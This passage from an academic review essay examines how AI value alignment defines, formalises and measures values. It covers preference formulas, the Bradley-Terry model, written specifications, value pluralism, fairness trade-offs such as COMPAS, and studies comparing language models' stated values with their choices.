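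Alignment researchers may even overlook work in computer science. McKinlay and colleagues found that most papers dealt with aligning one agent with one other, although computer scientists have extensively studied how groups of software agents develop shared norms. They suggest that alignment researchers may miss this work because it isn't called value alignment or doesn't use neural networks. If so, the problem is partly due to terminology and fashions in methods within a single discipline, and founding another wouldn't obviously solve it.

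McKinlay and colleagues also found no research explicitly aimed at helping people express their values, goals or preferences more accurately. But the interviews that Friedman and colleagues recommend serve much the same purpose. A search for papers on value alignment could easily miss such work, as could an alignment researcher using the same search terms.

Some gaps appear to remain however much people read. An anthropologist could explain very well why the bank's refusal letters humiliate people, and an engineer could read the whole account without learning what to change in the chatbot's training. Smart and colleagues want researchers to put thicker accounts of value into practice, but they only briefly outline the alternatives and don't build one.

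Good tests are also scarce. McKinlay and colleagues found no standard scenarios for comparing methods, and few studies in which people interacted with a system to test its alignment. Most researchers relied on simulations or theoretical proofs. In one simulation, a software agent learns to put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it in another agent's path. Hardly anyone would dispute this rule, so the simulation shows little about what the method would do when people's values conflict.

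So the failure to define values is mostly evidence that researchers don't read or don't use existing work. The founders' claim of a gap is stronger for the later steps of turning a definition into a training objective and checking the result. Even there, a new discipline could supply only part of the answer. Dönmez and Falenska point out that social science can clarify what values and norms are, but can't decide which should govern an AI system.

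The founders could reply that this work goes unread because reading it is nobody's job, and that a discipline would make it part of every student's training. That is plausible, but conferences could try something easier first. They could require authors to state the four things that Dönmez and Falenska list, and reviewers could reject papers that leave them out. If authors then explained their choices properly, better habits would have been enough. If they just added a sentence citing Schwartz because his theory is easy to program, the case for training people differently would be much stronger.

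## Whether values can be written down in a form software can use

Most alignment researchers never define values, but a group of computer scientists in Barcelona has tried to define them mathematically. If they succeed, an engineer could calculate how well a rule serves a value before applying it. Other researchers prefer to learn values from people's choices, write them out in ordinary language, or record the reasons behind them. Software can use the results of all four approaches. It is harder to determine how much of the original value those results preserve and who decided what it meant.

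### A value as a preference between states

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines a value as a preference between states of the world. Someone who values gender equality, for example, prefers a state in which men and women earn the same to one in which women earn less. The paper represents the preference as a number from −1 to 1, which is positive if the person prefers the new state to the old, negative if they prefer the old, and zero if they like both equally.

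The world moves from one state to another when somebody acts, and a norm changes where the action leads. Without taxes, payday leaves a worker richer by her whole salary. Under a 20% income tax, the same payday leaves her richer by only 80% of it. A norm's alignment with a value is the average preference over all the steps that are possible under the norm:

$$\text{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}(S,A,T)=\frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{paths}}\;\sum_{d=1}^{\text{length}(p)}\text{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\,p_F[d])}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{paths}}\text{length}(p)}$$

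- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ is the set of actions, and $T$ is the set of transitions, the steps by which an action takes the world from one state to another.
- $n$ is the norm, $v$ is the value, and $\alpha$ is the person or program whose preferences count.
- $p$ is a path, a series of transitions in which each starts where the previous one ended, and "paths" is the set of all paths that are possible once the norm applies.
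- $\text{length}(p)$ is the number of transitions in the path, and $d$ counts through them.
- $p_I[d]$ is the state at the start of transition $d$, and $p_F[d]$ is the state at its end.
- $\text{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}$ is how much $\alpha$ prefers the later state to the earlier one as far as value $v$ is concerned.
- $\text{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v}$ is the result, which is positive if the norm serves the value and negative if it works against it.

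The top of the fraction is the sum of the preferences for every transition on every path, and the bottom is the number of transitions. Most systems have too many paths to check them all, so Sierra and colleagues suggest sampling some at random.

Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 30, and their government is considering two norms. Norm A taxes both incomes at 20% and shares the money equally. It collects 2 and 6 and gives each person 4, so they end up with 12 and 28. Norm B raises both incomes by 40%, to 14 and 42.

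The government also needs a way to turn equality into a preference. It could use the fall in the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1. The index is the sum of the differences between all pairs of incomes, counting each pair in both directions, divided by twice the average income times the square of the number of people. At the start this is 40 divided by 160, or 0.25. Norm A narrows the difference between the two people from 20 to 16, so the index falls to 0.20. Norm B widens the difference to 28, but the average income rises in the same proportion, so the index stays at 0.25. Each norm produces one path with one transition, so no averaging is needed, and the scores are 0.05 for norm A and zero for norm B.

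But someone who cares about equality may care most about the person with least. If the government instead uses the rise in the lowest income, divided by the new figure, norm A scores about 0.17 (2 divided by 12) and norm B about 0.29 (4 divided by 14). By this measure, B looks better aligned with equality. Some philosophers would object that this measures concern for the poor, not equality. They may be right, but the government would have to settle this before using the formula, because the formula works equally well with either definition.

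### Who decides what equality means

Sierra and colleagues know this and give four possible preference functions for equality. The table shows the results of applying them to the two norms, with the income gap measured as a share of the higher income.

| What the person prefers | Poorer person, norm A | Poorer person, norm B | Richer person, norm A | Richer person, norm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller gap | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
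| A smaller gap, if their own income doesn't fall | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| A higher income of their own, if the gap doesn't widen | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| A higher income of their own, whatever the gap | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.29 |

The bottom row is hard to recognise as equality. In the row above it, the poorer person favours norm A and the richer person favours norm B, although they use the same definition. According to Sierra and colleagues, the simplest way to combine people's preferences is to average them. Here the average is zero for both norms, so a government that saw only the averages would think nobody minded which norm it chose.

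Sierra and colleagues tried their four functions on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 6 each, and if both betray, they get 3 each. If only one betrays, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The researchers compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of a third, and a graduated tax that took 5 from gains of 9, 3 from gains of 6 and nothing from gains of 3. They simulated 20,000 ten-round games for each comparison, with players choosing at random from the moves they were allowed.

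When one player's moves were fixed, a player who wanted only a smaller gap favoured the graduated tax. The flat tax did no better than no tax, because taking a third from both players leaves the ratio between their gains unchanged. Players who also cared about their own gains mostly had no favourite, and those who cared only about their own gains never ranked a tax above no tax. So the result depended largely on the choice of definition, as it did with the two incomes.

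If the preference is just the fall in inequality at each step, averaging over transitions also cancels out the steps in the middle, so only inequality at the start and the end affects the score. A country that was extremely unequal for nine years and equal in the tenth would score the same as one that became equal in the first year and stayed that way. Sierra and colleagues suggest that later versions could take account of fluctuations or give some states more weight.

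Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, used a similar approach to search for good norms automatically, though they scored only the final state. Their simulated society has 200 members, ten of whom try to evade tax. Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, so it runs from −1 to 1. Fairness depends on how many of the evaders end up in the poorest fifth, so a society that puts all ten there gets the highest fairness score, however harsh its fines. The search adjusts tax rates, payments, fines and the chance of catching evaders, keeping the versions that score best and combining them to make new ones.

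Montes and Sierra say that the designer decides what a value means. The position paper *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* presents this as a safeguard. If a program learns from examples of good behaviour, its goal stays hidden, perhaps even from the designer, whereas a designer who states the goal keeps more control. Stating the mathematics also benefits other researchers. According to *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, people who score how far a norm promotes a value often don't formalise the scoring, and Sierra's group is an exception.

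Designers can work out what a value means with the people who might use the software. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe doing this for uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers thought fairness meant that members should not ask for more help than they gave. A community supporting older people rejected this, because the older people usually asked for help without volunteering. That community thought fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

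Osman and d'Inverno put both meanings in a diagram that starts with the general value, branches into more specific versions of it, and ends in properties a computer can check. Even the single mothers' version leaves a choice about what to count. The app could count how often members offer help or how often someone accepts their offer. A member who often offers help but is never picked would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The diagram shows these alternatives to help people discuss them, but it doesn't replace that discussion.

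In this research, computer scientists turned a value from a concept into code without a new discipline. The work is precise about everything except how to choose the value's definition. Philosophers and the people affected would need to help with that choice.

### Learning a value from comparisons

Most developers of language models avoid defining a value by asking people to compare answers. An applicant who can't define a good refusal letter can still say which of two letters is better. To turn such comparisons into scores, researchers generally use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

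$$P(\text{A over B})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' scores, or rewards, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. The further A's reward rises above B's, the closer the probability gets to 100%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

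The formula is the two-option case of what Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the most common model of imperfectly rational choice in machine learning. In that model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to $e$ raised to the power of $\beta$ times the option's expected utility. $\beta$ represents how reliably people choose what they prefer. When it is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they approach certainty of choosing the best option. A researcher who sees only the choices can't separate $\beta$ from utility, because a careless person with a strong preference may make the same choices as a careful person with a weak one.

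Training estimates the rewards from the choices. Suppose the bank shows two refusal letters to 100 applicants, and 60 prefer the short one. The best-fitting rewards for the two letters differ by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If applicants also preferred the long letter to a third letter by 60 to 40, the formula would predict that about 69% would prefer the short letter to the third, even though nobody had compared those two.

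The difference of 0.41 has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps every applicant wavers, and would choose the short letter six times out of ten. Or perhaps 60% of applicants always prefer the short letter, while the other 40% always prefer the long one because it lists the debts they need to dispute. The reward is the same in both cases, so a chatbot trained to get the highest reward will learn to send the short letter. This does little harm if everyone wavers, but if there are two groups, 40% of applicants get the wrong letter every time.

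The bank could find out which explanation is right by asking everyone twice. If people waver independently, about 52% will give the same answer both times, but if there are two settled groups, everyone will. In that case, the bank could learn a separate reward for each group. So the loss comes from using one reward for everyone, and better preference data could partly repair it.

### What preferences leave out

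The case for preferences is strong. People can compare two letters in a minute without a theory of honesty or kindness, and the resulting reward model can score letters that nobody has compared. A single scale lets the program weigh clarity against tact, which it must do to choose which letter to send. If customers' views change, the bank can collect new comparisons and retrain the chatbot.

There is also a theoretical argument, based on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 proof that a single numerical scale, called a utility function, can represent people's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms of rationality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that the assumption behind this, that people try to satisfy their preferences, has been "wildly successful" in economics. They also think that learning rewards can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values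 on one scale, but they deny that preferences adequately account for human values in general.

One of their objections is that people make systematic mistakes, while the choice model treats mistakes as random. For example, borrowers may like a discount for paying early but resent a surcharge for paying late, even if they would pay the same amounts. A program that took both reactions at face value would draw false conclusions about what borrowers want. Learning people's biases along with their preferences doesn't necessarily help. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues her goals and a person who has the opposite goals and always acts against them. A preference for simpler explanations isn't enough to rule out the absurd one.

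People may also have no preference between two options without thinking them equally good. Suppose an applicant can't choose between a bank that protects her privacy better and one that explains its decisions better. If she thought they were equal, a free pen from one bank would settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. A rater who has to click on one of two answers can't express it either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using several scores for each option, or ranges instead of single numbers, though a program that used them would still need some way to choose.

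Their most important objection is that preference data usually leave out the values and reasons from which people form their preferences. Reasons help people deal with new situations. If the bank knows that applicants want the long letter because they need to dispute their debts, it can guess that they would also want a telephone number for complaints, which it could not guess from the 60/40 split.

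Economists have tried to correct for flawed preferences by excluding choices people make when they are addicted, misinformed or biased. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone must then decide what counts as addiction or full information, which preferences alone can't settle. Researchers also need some idea of a value before they can choose which comparisons to ask people to make. To find out whether a person has integrity, they have to ask about cases such as telling the truth when it would be unkind, and they wouldn't think of those cases unless they already knew roughly what integrity was.

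Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that suit a system's role and that the people affected have negotiated. For the bank's chatbot, one standard might be to give applicants the true reason for a refusal even if they would prefer a kinder one. This seems a better target, but the bank would still need a way to train the chatbot to meet it. It could ask raters which letter gives the real reason more clearly, instead of which they like better, and then apply the Bradley-Terry formula to their answers. The critique therefore applies more to the question developers usually ask raters than to the mathematics.

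### Principles in ordinary language

Developers can also tell a model in words how to behave. In constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic developed, a model uses a written set of principles to criticise its own answers. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text".

The main advantage of writing values in ordinary language is that people without technical training can read the text and argue about it. An applicant who learns that the chatbot is instructed to give "the main reason for the refusal in plain words" can complain if it gave a minor reason or used jargon. She could not make that complaint if all she had was a reward difference of 0.41. Developers can also change a sentence more easily than a mathematical model, and language models are good at interpreting ordinary language.

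Edelman and colleagues think values written as text often leave too much to interpretation. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers would do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't settle which is right, and the chatbot may interpret it differently next time. If the developers add "but be safe" after another answer causes harm, the chatbot may start refusing all medical questions. When developers ask the public for principles, they may also get slogans such as "Family Values", which can express a considered view about children or just loyalty to a political side.

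These are good objections to short principles, but weaker ones to written rules in general. Edelman and colleagues exempt the law from their criticism because it includes precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to particular roles. A specification could include similar things. It could say that a chatbot should explain the ideas behind an exam question unless the teacher allows direct answers, give the reason for this rule, and describe a few borderline cases. Its writers would then have done much of the interpreting themselves, but the document would be longer and would still not cover every request.

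Edelman and colleagues also complain that nobody can prove a model following a text will never recommend self-harm. That is true, but it is a problem with language models more than with text, since a developer who trained the same model on a more structured account of values couldn't prove this either.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and Tan Zhi-Xuan's earlier draft proposed "thick" models of choice. With some thirty co-authors, they now propose thick models of value, which would record how values relate to reasons, social practices and one another. Such a model should distinguish values from passing tastes and addictions, represent norms that people share, and help apply values to new situations. The proposal leaves open which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which restricts how people can form sentences without determining what they say.

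The proposals include several ways to restrict what counts as a value. A model might admit only what people consider part of living well, which would exclude wealth sought merely as a means to something else. It might require a norm to play a real part in a community's life, or a value to prove useful from many points of view. Or it might admit a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission.

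A thick model could help more with the two incomes than the formula or a set of comparisons could. If people want equality because the poor can't afford heating, the government has a reason to look at the lowest income. If they want it because the rich can buy political influence, it has a reason to look at the gap. But many people will have both reasons, and the model would need some way to decide between them.

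The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and others. A language model interviews people about a difficult decision, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, because asking which advice they preferred would produce familiar disagreements. Some people who had first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible said they would consider whether the girl could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. The researchers combine these judgements into a network and use it to identify the values that the group considers wisest.

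In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the figure comes from the method's developers, and Klingefjord is also a co-author of "Full-Stack Alignment". Participants' acceptance of the procedure doesn't show that the winning values were right. Filtering out ideology is risky too. For some Christians, following the Bible is a value in its own right, and an interviewer who keeps asking what lies behind it may turn it into something the researchers find easier to accept.

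The method also doesn't cover building the winning values into software, though developers could use them to choose or write the chatbot's answers.

Other researchers have built pieces of what a thick model would need. In one approach, software agents learn a group's norms by looking for shared behaviour that individual desires don't explain. In another, an agent simulates a negotiation with other people to work out which rules they would agree to. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations. Their larger ideas, such as intermediaries that would pay companies according to how much customers' lives improve, remain proposals. So it is too early to say whether thick models can keep the reasons behind a value and still be precise enough for engineers to build on.

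### Whether values form a system

Comparisons, specifications and thick models are all meant to guide software in cases nobody has discussed. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason to doubt that they can do this reliably.

Queloz begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that all the true things in the world are connected, while lies don't fit. Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent (they don't contradict one another) and coherent (people can infer some of them from others). For example, anyone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can infer that San Francisco is west of New York. A detective can expose a group of lying witnesses because their story eventually contradicts something she knows to be true. A language model trained on incomplete and partly false text could therefore, in principle, fill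 in the gaps and correct the errors.

Queloz argues that values are often not systematic, drawing on value pluralism, a view held by Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, among others. Pluralists think there are many distinct values, some of which conflict by their nature and not just because people lack time or money. They also think there is often no common unit for measuring what is gained and lost, and no general rule for deciding which value comes first. If so, there is little reason to expect truths about values to fit together as truths about geography do.

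Suppose a bank could catch more fraud by examining applicants' spending, which would improve security but reduce privacy. The bank can't conclude from this conflict that either value is a mistake, so it has no error to correct, whereas a detective whose witnesses contradict each other knows that at least one of them is wrong. A model trained on people's views about security and privacy has the same problem as the bank, and can't simply infer the missing answers from the ones it has. Queloz concludes that it will be much harder for language models to model values comprehensively than to model facts, and that people will have to do more of the deliberating themselves.

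This challenges several of the approaches above. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that judging values by their consequences eventually means treating them as commensurable, or measurable on a common scale. Edelman and colleagues suspect that values tend to support one another, and suggest that a broader value can sometimes settle a conflict. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first. A pluralist could agree that this sometimes works, but add that respect may be a reason both to tell someone a painful truth and to withhold it.

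Some philosophers deny that such conflicts are real. Utilitarians hold that the only ultimate obligation is to bring about as much utility as possible, so security and privacy matter only as far as they contribute to it. The psychologist Joshua Greene finds utilitarianism attractive for AI partly because it offers a single system for weighing values. Kantians argue that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if a person can't fulfil two duties together, one of them was never a duty. If either view is right, a complete model is possible in principle. But philosophers have argued about both views for more than two centuries, so the bank can't rely on them agreeing soon when it builds its software.

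A better reply accepts most of pluralism. Queloz concedes that people can compare values without a common unit. A loan officer can reasonably judge, without a formula, that privacy matters more than a small reduction in fraud, and she might judge differently if the fraud were serious. A system might learn from many examples of such judgements, as a new loan officer learns from her colleagues. It also wouldn't need a complete model of ethics, because most software has a limited job, and lawmakers and institutions have already settled many of the conflicts that arise in it. The law may specify, for instance, which of an applicant's records the bank can examine. In a separate paper, Queloz (2025) argues that how systematic an AI model needs to be depends on why people want it to be systematic, which is compatible with asking for less from software that does less.

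This reply seems right but limited, because judgements that depend heavily on context are a poor guide to unfamiliar cases, which are where people most want advice. Queloz also thinks that practical decisions are partly personal, so a good answer from a machine may not replace a person's own. Leuenberger used this point in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025) to argue against moral advisers tailored to individual users. Queloz replied in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), agreeing that the lack of system counts against such advisers and adding that it also limits general-purpose ones. The reply therefore works best for software like the bank's loan system and worst for a general chatbot, which may have to discuss loans, exams and abortion.

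## Whether values in software can be measured

Stating a value, as a formula or in ordinary language, doesn't show whether the finished software serves it. That has to be measured, but values such as fairness and honesty can't be observed directly. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence, and political scientists with ideology. Computer scientists have begun to borrow their methods, first for software that predicts crime or loan default and more recently for language models.

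### Measuring what nobody can observe

Social scientists call a concept that nobody can observe directly a "construct". To measure one, they need a measurement model, a set of assumptions that links the construct to things people can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts with height, because measuring even a visible property requires some assumptions. Each ruler reading equals the person's true height plus an error. If the errors are random, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But a study of dating websites found that men and women both overstated their height, men more often and by more. Averaging those figures would exaggerate the difference between the sexes, however many profiles a researcher collected.

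Social status is harder to measure. A researcher could use income as a stand-in, but would then rank a wealthy artist who earns little far too low. Even income can be mismeasured. Britain's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

A good measure must be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Many American school districts scored teachers by the change in their pupils' test results. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

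A measure of the values in software needs to be reliable, but it also needs construct validity, which is the degree to which it captures the concept it is meant to measure. Bathroom scales that always show 70 kilos are reliable, but they don't measure weight. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
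| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Arrest records include false arrests and leave out crimes that led to no arrest |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other good measures of the concept? | A teacher gets a low score but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents |
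| Discriminant validity | Is it picking up something else? | Predicted medical costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that it leaves out? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the concept? | Low income goes with poor health, but not among students from rich families |
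| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Teachers narrow their lessons to what the test covers |

In the medical example, American health systems used software to choose patients for extra care. The programmes were meant for patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted costs. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Researchers analysed one model and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were black. They discovered the cause by comparing predicted costs with patients' health, which took good data and ordinary statistics but no new theory of justice.

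### From a broad idea to a score

Wallach and Jacobs later joined other researchers in extending this argument to language models. In the position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) distinguish four levels:

- **The background concept** is everything people might mean by a word.
- **The systematized concept** is an explicit definition that specifies what to look for.
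- **The measurement instruments** are the guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules that produce the numbers.
- **The measurements** are the numbers themselves.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. A team would choose which groups to consider, then define demeaning text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. It would write instructions for the people who count these patterns, then add up the counts. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational". They could raise this objection without knowing how to program, but only if the team had written down its definition.

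AI researchers often build a test for a broad concept without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts.

Wallach and colleagues think engineers can use this framework without consulting a social scientist, although they recommend consulting one when the stakes are high. If they are right, the need to measure values is a weak argument for a new discipline, because the methods already exist and most engineers just haven't learned them.

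### A fairness conflict in numbers

Good methods don't help people choose between reasonable measures of the same value. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from the north of a city and 100 from the south. If it lent to everyone, 50 northerners and 20 southerners would default. Its software flags applicants who are predicted to default. In each group, it flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

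| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Share of defaulters the software catches | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flagged people who would default | 80% | 80% |
| Share of repayers it wrongly flags | 20% | 5% |

The software treats the groups equally by two measures and very unequally by the third. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship:

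$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

- $\text{FPR}$, the false positive rate, is the share of repayers that the software wrongly flags.
- $p$, the base rate, is the share of the group that would default.
- $\text{PPV}$, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would default.
- $\text{FNR}$, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters that the software misses.

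The formula follows from counting people. For each repayer in the group there are $p/(1-p)$ defaulters, which is 1 in the north and 0.25 in the south. The software catches a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them, here 0.8. For each defaulter it catches, it wrongly flags $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ repayers, here 0.25. Multiplying these gives the share of repayers wrongly flagged, which is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, in the north and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, in the south.

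The gap comes from the groups' different base rates, so better programming can't close it while the other two measures stay equal at 80%. The bank could move the inequality to another measure, for example by wrongly flagging 20% of repayers in both groups while still catching 80% of defaulters. It would then wrongly flag 16 southerners instead of 4, and only half of the flagged southerners would default, compared with 80% of the flagged northerners.

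The conflict disappears if the groups have the same base rate or if the software never flags a repayer. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for software that gives each person a risk score. Their first condition is that the scores are calibrated, so that in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% default. The second is that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that repayers do too. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

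The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in criminal courts, has the same structure. In the Florida data that Chouldechova studied, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica correctly found that the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, also correctly found that the share of defendants rated high-risk who reoffended was about equal for the two groups.

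But COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. The formula works for any records, including misleading ones, so it can't be used to check whether the base rates are valid.

### What the conflict leaves open

The formula proves that the bank can't have all three equalities at once, but not that fairness is unmeasurable, since every figure in the table is exact. Jacobs and Wallach, like Mulligan and colleagues, trace the COMPAS dispute to different ideas of fairness. Northpointe measured whether a high score means the same thing for everyone who gets it, while ProPublica measured whether both groups suffer errors equally. Choosing between these measures means choosing between values, and Jacobs and Wallach worry that the mathematics hides this choice from the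 people it affects. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

The right measure may depend on what happens to the people the software flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests comparing missed cases when a flag only leads to a second look, and false positives when it leads to detention. For a score that a doctor interprets, calibration matters most. A bank that only asks flagged applicants for another payslip is doing something like screening, but if it refuses them outright, those wrongly flagged have a much stronger complaint.

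Some philosophers doubt that unequal false positive rates show unfairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) discusses a student, Filbert, who deserved an A and got a B. In his section of the class, students who deserved an A were four times as likely to get a B as in the other section. He can't conclude that being in that section raised his own risk, because the rate also depends on how many strong students each section has. Similarly, if the bank's software ignores addresses, a northerner with the same record would get the same result living in the south.

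This is convincing as long as a record means the same thing in both places. If the bank used to charge northerners more for loans, some will have missed payments they could have made if they had been charged the same as southerners. Treating equal records equally would then continue the old unfairness, and comparing false positive rates might at least prompt someone to investigate.

The conflict is also smaller when the groups' default rates are closer. If 40 southerners would default instead of 20, the same software would wrongly flag 8 of the 60 repayers, or about 13%, against 20% in the north. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who use such software rarely need exact equality. It shows, using mathematical analysis and five real datasets, that many possible models come close to equality on all three measures if the base rates differ only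 moderately. For exact equality, *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examines seven common measures and identifies 12 combinations, each of at most three measures, that can hold together but not with any of the other measures added.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of such measures can certify that software is fair. Each measure compares the groups in only one respect. As long as the groups' data differ at all, software can pass every test on the list and fail another not on it, even if the base rates are equal. Adding well-chosen tests reduces the largest difference that can remain, but never guarantees that it is zero.

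The theorem counts any difference between the groups as possible unfairness, which seems too broad. If northerners are younger, a test that compares average ages will fail even if no one has been wronged. Still, the practical lesson is sound. An auditor can use measures to find particular kinds of unfairness, but not to certify that there is none.

### Giving questionnaires to language models

It is less clear what there is to measure in language models. The easiest method is to give a model a questionnaire designed for people, such as the Schwartz survey that researchers gave to 106 models. The results are easy to compare across models, but the evidence that Schwartz's questionnaires are valid comes from studies of people. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) doubt that a score for valuing hedonism says anything meaningful about a language model, especially as models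 answer surveys in systematically different ways from people. Wallach and colleagues also warn against using human tests on AI without checking what the tests measure in AI.

One way to check a language model's answers about values is to see whether they predict anything else. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, they had a language model write one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. They recruited 27 people with relevant cultural backgrounds to check a sample of 90.

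Shen and colleagues then gave seven models two separate tasks. In one, the model rated its agreement with a value in a given scenario. In the other, it chose between the two actions. They worded each task in eight ways and averaged the answers. In a scenario about work in India, for example, one model rejected the value of social power but chose to make decisions for its team and enforce deadlines.

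The results look very different depending on the measure. Shen and colleagues report F1 scores, which here show how well the two tasks matched in cases where a model rejected a value. A perfect match would score 1 and random answers about 0.3. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.18. Yet the stated value and the chosen action conflicted in only 14% to 19% of the 7,392 pairs.

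Both figures are correct. The models accepted most values in both tasks, so their answers mostly matched, but they were much less consistent about the values they rejected. Of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 mismatches, 1,385 were values it had rejected and then acted on. The high match rate is also less impressive than it seems, because a model that accepted 80% of values at random in each task would match itself 68% of the time. So for most of these models, stated values predict choices somewhat better than chance, but not well enough to rely on.

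It is also doubtful whether the second task measures behaviour, since choosing between two written sentences is more like answering another questionnaire. Some items are debatable. One treats publicly criticising members of one's religious group as a sign of disloyalty, although a loyal member might do that. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices may oversimplify decisions and that they didn't test models in conversation.

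### Comparing a model's judgements with people's

Other researchers ask models to judge what someone else did and compare the answers with human ones. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models marked claims as true or false, such as the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice. Their method searches for the set of answers that fit together best according to the model, without showing it any human answers.

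With this method, each of the four models agreed with at least 81% of 2,024 human judgements sampled from a collection called Norm Bank. On a second test, the results depended heavily on the kind of question. One small model, Mistral-7B, improved from 67% to 96% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 49%, about chance, to 60% on questions about which of two experiences was more pleasant.

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that models acquire some capacity for moral reasoning before developers train them to be assistants. But the test measures whether a model can predict what people will call wrong. That ability may be necessary for acting on moral judgements, but it isn't sufficient, since a skilled con artist has it too.

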